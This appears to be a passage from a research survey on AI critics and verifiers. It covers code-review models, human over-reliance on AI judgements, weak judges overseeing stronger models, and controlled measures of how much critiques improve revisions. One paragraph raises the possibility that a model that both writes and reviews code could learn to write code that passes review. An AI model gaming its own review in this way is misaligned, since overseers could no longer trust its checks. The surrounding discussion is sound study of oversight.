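An invented error costs the reader time if they check it, and can lead to a wrong decision if they don't. In December 2025, OpenAI's code-review team described this cost with a formula. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, value a comment at

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

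Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes of later work and an incorrect one wastes 20 minutes on top of the time spent checking it. If checking takes 10 minutes, the comment is worth making when it is at least 38% likely to be correct. If checking takes 40 minutes, it has to be at least 75% likely. If checking takes 60 minutes, even a comment that is certain to be correct saves no time overall.

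Checking a review comment can take an hour. In a talk titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) recalled rejecting a comment at first and discovering only after an hour's work that it was right. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate the reviewer also struggled to judge comments on code that wasn't theirs.

Critiques also affect where people look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review programs with planted problems. Each developer did one review alone, one starting from a review by GPT-4, which had no special training as a critic, and one starting from a review that listed every planted problem. When given GPT-4's review, developers kept 89% of the problems it reported and mostly looked at the parts of the code it had commented on. They found more minor problems than when they worked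 alone, but no more serious ones. The complete review still saved them no time, because they had to understand and check each comment, and they still concentrated on the places it mentioned. A better critic would therefore still steer people's attention, although this does less harm if the critic misses little.

These studies don't separately report how often people catch a critic's invented errors. The closest evidence comes from people who saw a model's judgements or answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built a fact-checking model and tested it on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The model judged 87.7% of them correctly, while a majority vote of human raters got 80.6%. But people did better on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident (71.3% against 60.5%). Leaving only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy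 to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave raters various kinds of help with the sentences left to them. When raters saw the model's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on the model too much. When they saw only search results and quotations, they did better where the model was right and no worse where it was wrong, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. But as the raters gained practice, even the quotations stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

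*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern on 122 low-confidence questions. One form of help that exposed people to the model's answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly. On questions the model had answered incorrectly, the change in accuracy was not statistically significant, and people adopted the model's wrong answer more than half the time. A critique may be easier to resist than an answer because it points to something specific the reader can check. But the results suggest that a critic for human readers should show its evidence first and perhaps leave out its verdict.

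### When the judge is weaker than the critic

Critics may eventually review work that no available person fully understands. Researchers approximate that situation by using a weaker model as the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested this on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles. A strong model answers a problem and argues for its answer. The same model, acting as critic, then agrees or disagrees and gives reasons, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. The baseline has no critic.

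The researchers measured accuracy with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who judged correctly had checked the claims themselves.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from the critic | Judge checks claims, no critic (%) | Judge checks claims, with critic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99 | 98 |
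| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Judges benefited mainly by accepting fewer wrong answers. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Because these two differences occurred in the same pairs, the experiment can't show which one matters more, and five pairs is a small sample. The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge.

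A single critique provided almost all of the benefit. In the pairs where the critic helped, further rounds of argument left 94–99% of the verdicts unchanged. Extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain the benefit, because on the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second model that argued for its own answer did not produce the same gain.

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, found that weak models can be much better at criticism than at solving problems. Eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, wrote 352 mathematics questions and answered one another's. An answer counted as correct unless a critic named a specific error and the judges upheld the claim. A panel of models judged the claims first, and people with advanced degrees decided the cases where the panel was not unanimous. With GPT-5.4 as the reference, the models answered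 16–99% of questions correctly, but all were reliable critics, with agreement rates of 88–96%.

Weak models also judged these claims well. When GPT-3.5 or another model replaced the human judges, the ranking of the eight models hardly changed (rank correlations were between 0.98 and 1). This doesn't show that the individual judgements were equally accurate, because when models differ this much in ability, their ranking can stay the same despite many mistakes. Agreement can also be high when judges miss errors, if most answers are right. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, much stronger models accepted many flawed proofs. The safer conclusion is that a weak judge can often confirm a specific error once a critic has pointed it out, which meta-verification also assumes.

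### Critics in code review at AI laboratories

AI laboratories now use critics in their engineering work. OpenAI's reviewer checks every pull request (a proposed set of changes to a program) in the company's internal code. Unlike CriticGPT, which was given only a short program, it can search the whole codebase and run code. Trębacz and colleagues chose to let it miss some bugs so that it would make fewer false comments, because engineers stop using a reviewer that makes too many.

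The critic used to train code-writing models is separate from the one that helps people review code, and has the opposite priorities. It should catch as many mistakes as possible, and false alarms matter less. It can also use information about the task that the human-facing critic wouldn't have. Using one critic for both purposes could go wrong in either setting. For example, a generator trained on the shared critic's feedback might write overly cautious code that annoys the people who work with it.

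Authors change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, or 46% when OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote the entire pull request. These figures measure usefulness better than correctness, since an engineer may ignore a true but trivial comment or act on a false one.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system in which several agents look for bugs, check one another's findings to remove false ones, and rank the rest by severity. A person still decides whether to approve the change. After Anthropic introduced the system, the share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the system's findings as incorrect, according to figures that InfoQ (2026) also reported in April. This rate counts only the false findings that engineers noticed and marked, and OpenAI's experience suggests that false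 findings can be hard to notice.

Neither company has published a controlled comparison of engineers working with and without its reviewer. Trębacz reports that some people have begun to treat a clean review as proof that code is safe to deploy. This may be worse than invented bugs, because a missed bug leaves no comment for anyone to check. At OpenAI, the same model writes and reviews code, so it could miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make or learn to write code that passes review. The company tracks how often approved changes later need a bug fix and says this has become less common, but it gives no figures.

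## How much of the improvement comes from the critique

In *Self-Refine* (2023), Madaan and colleagues had one language model write an answer, criticise it and revise it, without extra training. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues replied the same year that this loop often fails on reasoning problems without outside feedback and can make answers worse.

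Part of the disagreement is about what counts as help from a critique. Xi and colleagues point out that many prompting methods used an answer key or another outside check to decide which answers to revise. Such a check raises accuracy even if the critiques are worthless. Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time, and revision repairs 10% of its wrong answers and damages 15% of its right ones. Revising everything lowers accuracy to 55%. If a check keeps the right answers from being revised, accuracy rises to 64%. If the generator also gets up to ten tries at each wrong answer, with the same chance of success each time, accuracy reaches 86%.

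The table lists this and other ways in which a revised answer can improve without a good diagnosis.

| Possible cause of the improvement | Control that tests it |
|---|---|
| The generator gets a second attempt | Ask for a revision without giving a critique |
| The loop uses more computation | Spend the same computation on independent answers |
| An outside check protects right answers | Remove the check, or give it to every method |
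| The generator learns that its answer is wrong | Say only "this is wrong" |
| The critic solves the problem itself | Compare the revision with the critic's own answer |

Researchers can also replace the critique with one that isn't specific to the answer. A generic critique gives advice that would suit any answer. A mismatched critique was written for a different answer, so it has the usual length, tone and detail but doesn't apply.

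### Unaided revision in recent models

*Beyond Output Critique* (2026) still describes unaided verbal self-feedback as brittle and useful mostly for large models that already reason well. Recent results suggest that asking a model to reconsider its answer now changes accuracy little on average. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) challenged models' answers to science questions with stock messages that contained nothing specific to the problem. The accuracy of Qwen3-max, a large model, went from 66.0% to 67.0% in chemistry, from 58.0% to 58.8% in earth science and from 51.2% to 48.8% in biology. The biology percentages imply a test of 172 questions, so the drop was a net loss of four correct answers.

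Those four questions are the difference between eight repairs and twelve losses, which gives a repair rate of 9.5% and a damage rate of 13.6%. (The paper's text gives the damage as 6.98% of the initially right answers, but the accuracies add up only if that is a share of all questions.)

A reasoning model can also improve a lot on a second attempt for reasons that have little to do with the critique. In Xi and colleagues' test of a reasoning model on TheoremQA, a critic trained only by supervised fine-tuning helped almost as much as Critique-RL did. Yet its verdicts were right 24.4% of the time, compared with 51.1% for Critique-RL's, and approving every answer would have scored 21.6%. The most likely explanation is that most of the improvement came from answering again. For example, the generator may have finished solutions it had cut short the first time. A revision without a critique would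 have tested this, but the paper doesn't include one.

### When repeated revision stops helping

Xie and colleagues model repeated revision as a process with two states, right and wrong, in which the repair rate r and the damage rate d stay fixed. The earlier formula for accuracy after revision then applies to every round and gives the rule

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ(1 − d) + (1 − aₜ)r = r + (1 − r − d)aₜ.

Accuracy stops changing when the repairs balance the damage, so that (1 − a\*)r = a\*d. Solving for a\* gives the limit stated earlier,

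a\* = r ÷ (r + d).

Subtracting a\* from both sides of the rule gives

aₜ₊₁ − a\* = (1 − r − d)(aₜ − a\*).

Each round therefore multiplies the distance from a\* by 1 − r − d. The table shows the results for the two critics in Xie and colleagues' simulation, which starts at 10% accuracy, and for the same critics with a generator that starts at 80%.

| Critic | Start (%) | 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | Limit |
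|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong: r = 0.30, d = 0.10 | 10 | 36 | 52 | 70 | 75 |
| Weak: r = 0.15, d = 0.30 | 10 | 21 | 26 | 32 | 33 |
| Strong | 80 | 78 | 77 | 75 | 75 |
| Weak | 80 | 59 | 47 | 36 | 33 |

One round changes accuracy by (r + d)(a\* − a), where a\* = r/(r + d), so a critic with fixed rates helps only while the generator's accuracy a is below a\*. The strong critic raises a poor generator's accuracy several-fold, but lowers the accuracy of any generator that is already right more than 75% of the time.

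Answering afresh each time is a special case of the model, with r = a and d = 1 − a. The accuracy of a single answer then stays the same, although a vote or a classifier can still pick the best of several. In the simulation, a strong critic with a weak classifier beat a strong classifier alone. But Xie and colleagues chose the rates, so this result illustrates the model but does not test it.

Their experiments on MBPP+ come closer to testing this. Qwen2.5-Coder solves 77.8% of the problems at the first attempt. With GPT-4o as critic, one round repaired 17% of the wrong programs and damaged 5.4% of the right ones. At those rates, repairs and damage balance at an accuracy of 76%, just below the starting point. Accuracy fell to 77.5% after one round and 74.6% after five. The critic trained with CTRL repaired only 11% of the wrong programs but damaged only 1.8% of the right ones, which raises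 the limit to 86%. Accuracy rose to 78.8% after one round.

It then stayed near that level and was 78.7% after five rounds, whereas the rule predicts about 82%. On CodeContests, the rates from the first round predict 22% after five rounds, but the actual figure was 16.2%. The rates evidently change between rounds. The easiest errors are probably fixed first, and the loop stops revising a program once the critic has approved it. The limit is therefore more useful for checking whether a critic is good enough for a particular generator than for predicting how much repeated revision will help.

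### The same computation spent on more answers

Xi and colleagues compared K runs of the loop with 3K independent answers, taking a majority vote wherever a method had several answers. Only the generator of the independent answers had received further reinforcement learning for correct answers. The table gives accuracy on MATH for 7-billion-parameter models.

| K | Vote over 3K answers (%) | Vote over K runs of the loop (%) |
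|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4 | 58.4 |
| 2 | 55.0 | 59.1 |
| 4 | 56.8 | 65.9 |

Counting outputs slightly understates the loop's computation, because the critic and the reviser read longer inputs. But one run of the loop, with three outputs, also beat a vote over twelve answers. The loop would use more computation than that vote only if its outputs each took, on average, more than four times as much as one of the vote's answers. The comparison leaves out the computation used to train the critic, which matters less the more often a developer uses the critic.

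Extra computation therefore doesn't explain the gain on MATH, but training aimed at the second attempt might explain much of it. Xi and colleagues also tested SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to train a generator to correct its own answers. SCoRe reached 56.5%, compared with 49.8% for the generator trained only to answer and 58.4% for Critique-RL. The separate critic was only 1.9 points better than self-correction, though it was at a disadvantage because its generator was frozen.

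*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which a model without additional training writes eight solutions and revises each over four rounds. In each round, the model continues or rewrites the solution, criticises it and corrects it. A majority vote then picks the answer. The method's lead over a plain vote among eight solutions is weak evidence of efficiency, because it takes 104 outputs instead of 8. The more useful comparison is with a version that removes the critique and keeps the other steps.

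| Model and benchmark | Vote over 8 solutions | Revision without critiques | Revision with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH500 | 29.4 | 55.6 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, OlympiadBench | 12.5 | 23.0 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 79.0 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OlympiadBench | 39.5 | 44.9 | 47.2 |

On MATH500, critiques account for 2.4 of the 28.6 points gained by the smaller model and 1.2 of the 2.6 gained by the larger one. These shares may be too high, because the version without critiques produced only 72 outputs. The critiques came from the same untrained model, so a trained critic could well contribute more.

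### Changing only the content of the critique

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, compared a full critique with the bare message "The answer is wrong!" The generator had up to ten attempts at each question and stopped once it answered correctly. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the full critiques with access to the right answer and, for some tests, a worked solution.

Llama 4 Maverick's final score on AIME 2024 was 46.6% with the bare message and 73.3% with full critiques. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, its scores were 85.9% and 96.5%. Two other Llama models gained 27 and 33 points on AIME from the full critiques, and 7 and 13 on GPQA. Both conditions allowed the same number of attempts and used the same outside check, so the difference must come from the content of the critiques. On some multiple-choice tests, the models often kept returning to the same one or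 two options, although a generator could in principle use the bare message to eliminate them one at a time.

These gains are probably larger than a trained critic could achieve, because a critic in ordinary use can't see the solution. The researchers masked the final answer when it appeared in full but left the intermediate steps, so a critique could still reveal most of the solution. The 27-point gain on AIME is also only eight problems. The experiment couldn't show whether critiques lead a model to change right answers to wrong ones, because only wrong answers were revised.

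*Critique-GRPO* (2025) found the same ordering when two Qwen models revised their failed solutions. Full critiques led to a successful revision for 55.4% of questions with Qwen2.5-7B and 20.0% with Qwen3-8B. Both rates were higher than with a bare note about correctness or with critiques that included the right answer, even though only 60% and 50% of the full critiques of wrong solutions were valid. This suggests that the explanations did more than supply an answer.

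*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* has the most complete set of controls. Qwen3-8B revised the same WritingBench drafts under four conditions, with the same prompt and evaluator. The table shows how much the score changed on a 100-point scale.

| What the generator received | Change in score |
|---|---|
| No critique | +0.97 |
| A generic critique | +1.01 |
| The trained critic's critique of a different text | +0.55 |
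| The trained critic's critique of this text | +2.78 |

A second attempt alone produced about a third of the gain. The remaining 1.8 points depended on a critique that fitted the text. The untrained 120-billion-parameter critic produced a gain of 1.49 points, only half a point more than the generator achieved without a critique. Critic training therefore more than tripled the part of the gain that came from the critique itself.

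The mismatched critiques concerned different requests, so they are fairly easy to beat. A stricter control would use a critique of another draft written for the same request. That would separate advice that depends on the draft from advice the critic could have given after reading only the request.

*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) measures how a critique changes a model's scoring of an existing solution, using a related placebo, a critique borrowed from elsewhere. With the placebo's effect subtracted, a relevant critique changed the scores where the error occurred, but a reference solution did not. The experiment measures scoring rather than revision, but it supports the idea that a critique carries information about an error's location that a correct answer doesn't.

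### Useful corrections and wrongful yielding

A generator that changes its answer whenever someone objects will correct some mistakes and abandon some right answers. If the two effects are equal, accuracy stays the same and hides both. Xu and colleagues built ReCrit to train them separately. Their reward depends on the answer before and after the challenge:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
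|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

Losing a right answer lowers the reward by 1.6, while repairing a wrong one raises it by 1.1. A reward based only on the final answer would change by the same amount in both cases. During training, the stock messages were hostile, neutral or supportive, so the generator could not use their tone as a guide.

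The next table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over the three science benchmarks. The repair and damage rates are approximate because they are calculated from the averages.

| Training | First answer (%) | After the challenge (%) | Repair rate (%) | Damage rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3 | 45.4 | 5 | 6 |
| Reward for the final answer | 44.9 | 45.0 | 7 | 8 |
| ReCrit, without the final step | 46.6 | 53.0 | 15 | 4 |
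| ReCrit, complete | 46.6 | 55.6 | 25 | 10 |

Rewarding the final answer made the model correct wrong answers more often but also spoil right ones more often, so accuracy barely changed. ReCrit's reward tripled the original repair rate and lowered the damage rate. In the complete system, another model then reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and chooses the final answer, which is in effect a third attempt at the question. This step raises accuracy by a further 2.6 points but more than doubles the damage rate.

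The criticism had no content that could explain these corrections, so a generator that has learned to reconsider well can gain six to nine points from a stock challenge. A control without critiques is therefore especially important when developers train the generator to revise, as Xi and colleagues did with 12,000 example revisions before training their critic.

### When the critic could solve the problem itself

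*RealCritic* (2025), a benchmark, scores a critique by whether it leads to a correct solution. This requires no reference critiques and gives no credit for plausible but unhelpful text. The benchmark covers five open-ended mathematics tasks and three multiple-choice ones. It tests models on critiquing their own solutions, critiquing other models' solutions, and critiquing over several rounds.

Like the refinement reward, though, it also gives credit to a critic that solves the problem itself. Comparing the revised answers with the critic's own answers would show when this happens. For example, in the small AIME test described earlier, the critic could solve more problems alone than the other model did with its advice. A critique is more clearly useful when the revised answers are better than those either model can produce alone.

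### Failures of the critic and failures of the reviser

A small gain may also mean that the critique was right but the revision failed. In *LEDGE*, Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues (2026) separated critique failures from revision failures in image generation. An image generator draws a picture from a prompt such as "four handbags", a critic compares the picture with the prompt, and an image editor carries out the critic's instruction. Their benchmark, GenEval, records which requirement each picture violates, so they could write the correct instruction for every failure and give it to the same editor.

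They tested 2,212 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, of which 1,324 had failed. The score averages accuracy over six kinds of task.

| Source of the instruction | Score | Repair rate (%) | Damage rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 42.2 | – | – |
| Generic request to match the prompt | 49.9 | 18.6 | 7.1 |
| Untrained critic | 50.9 | 17.1 | 2.6 |
| Critic trained on correct instructions | 59.4 | 31.7 | 2.0 |
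| Correct instructions | 64.3 | 38.7 | 0 |

The untrained critic repaired slightly fewer pictures than the generic request did. Its only advantage was leaving more of the good pictures alone. It often got the diagnosis backwards. When pictures had too few objects, its instructions were to remove objects 84 times and to add them 33 times. The trained critic gave much better instructions and did less damage.

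Even correct instructions left 61% of the failures unrepaired, and a better critic can't help with those. For pictures with the wrong number of objects, drawing a new picture repaired 15 of 58 failures, while editing with the correct instruction repaired 13. Over all tasks in the same sample, drawing a new picture repaired 16% of failures, while editing with the correct instruction repaired 37%.

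The size of the trained critic's lead in the table is uncertain because the same detector supplied its training labels and scored the results. A person checked 40 repairs from each critic and confirmed 80% of the untrained critic's but only 60% of the trained critic's. Adjusting for these confirmation rates reduces the trained critic's lead in the share of pictures that pass from 9.0 to 3.4 percentage points.

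In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), Jiang, Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on language models. A program reported every remaining rule violation in a text, such as a missing word or a wrong word count, and each model could revise up to eight times. Success rates ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. Weaker models differed widely even when they started from the same drafts. Llama 3.1 8B met the length requirements in 76–85% of cases, compared with 8–34% for three other small models.

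The strongest current models can thus follow exact feedback on simple rules almost perfectly, so most of their remaining failures on such tasks would come from faulty critiques. Feedback on reasoning may be harder to follow. In *Feedback Friction*, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking stayed below the accuracy it could have reached by using all the feedback, and most of its persistent errors came from not following clear and accurate critiques. Newer models may follow such critiques more reliably.

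### The main comparisons

The table gives the gain over each study's most relevant control, in points on that study's own scale, so the gains aren't comparable between rows. The damage rate is for the critique condition, except for ReCrit, where it is for the trained generator. A dash means the study gives no figure for that comparison.

| Study | Generator | Task | Control | Gain over control | Damage rate (%) |
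|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | Vote over three answers | 6.0 | – |
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | CodeContests | Untrained critic | 3.4 | 11 |
| Bilal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH500 | Revision without critiques | 2.4 | – |
| *Feedback Friction* | Llama 4 Maverick | AIME 2024 | "The answer is wrong!" | 26.7 | Excluded by design |
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | WritingBench | Generic critique | 1.8 | – |
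| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | Science questions | Same stock challenge, untrained generator | 10.2 | 10 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a separate editor | GenEval | Generic instruction | 9.5 | 2 |
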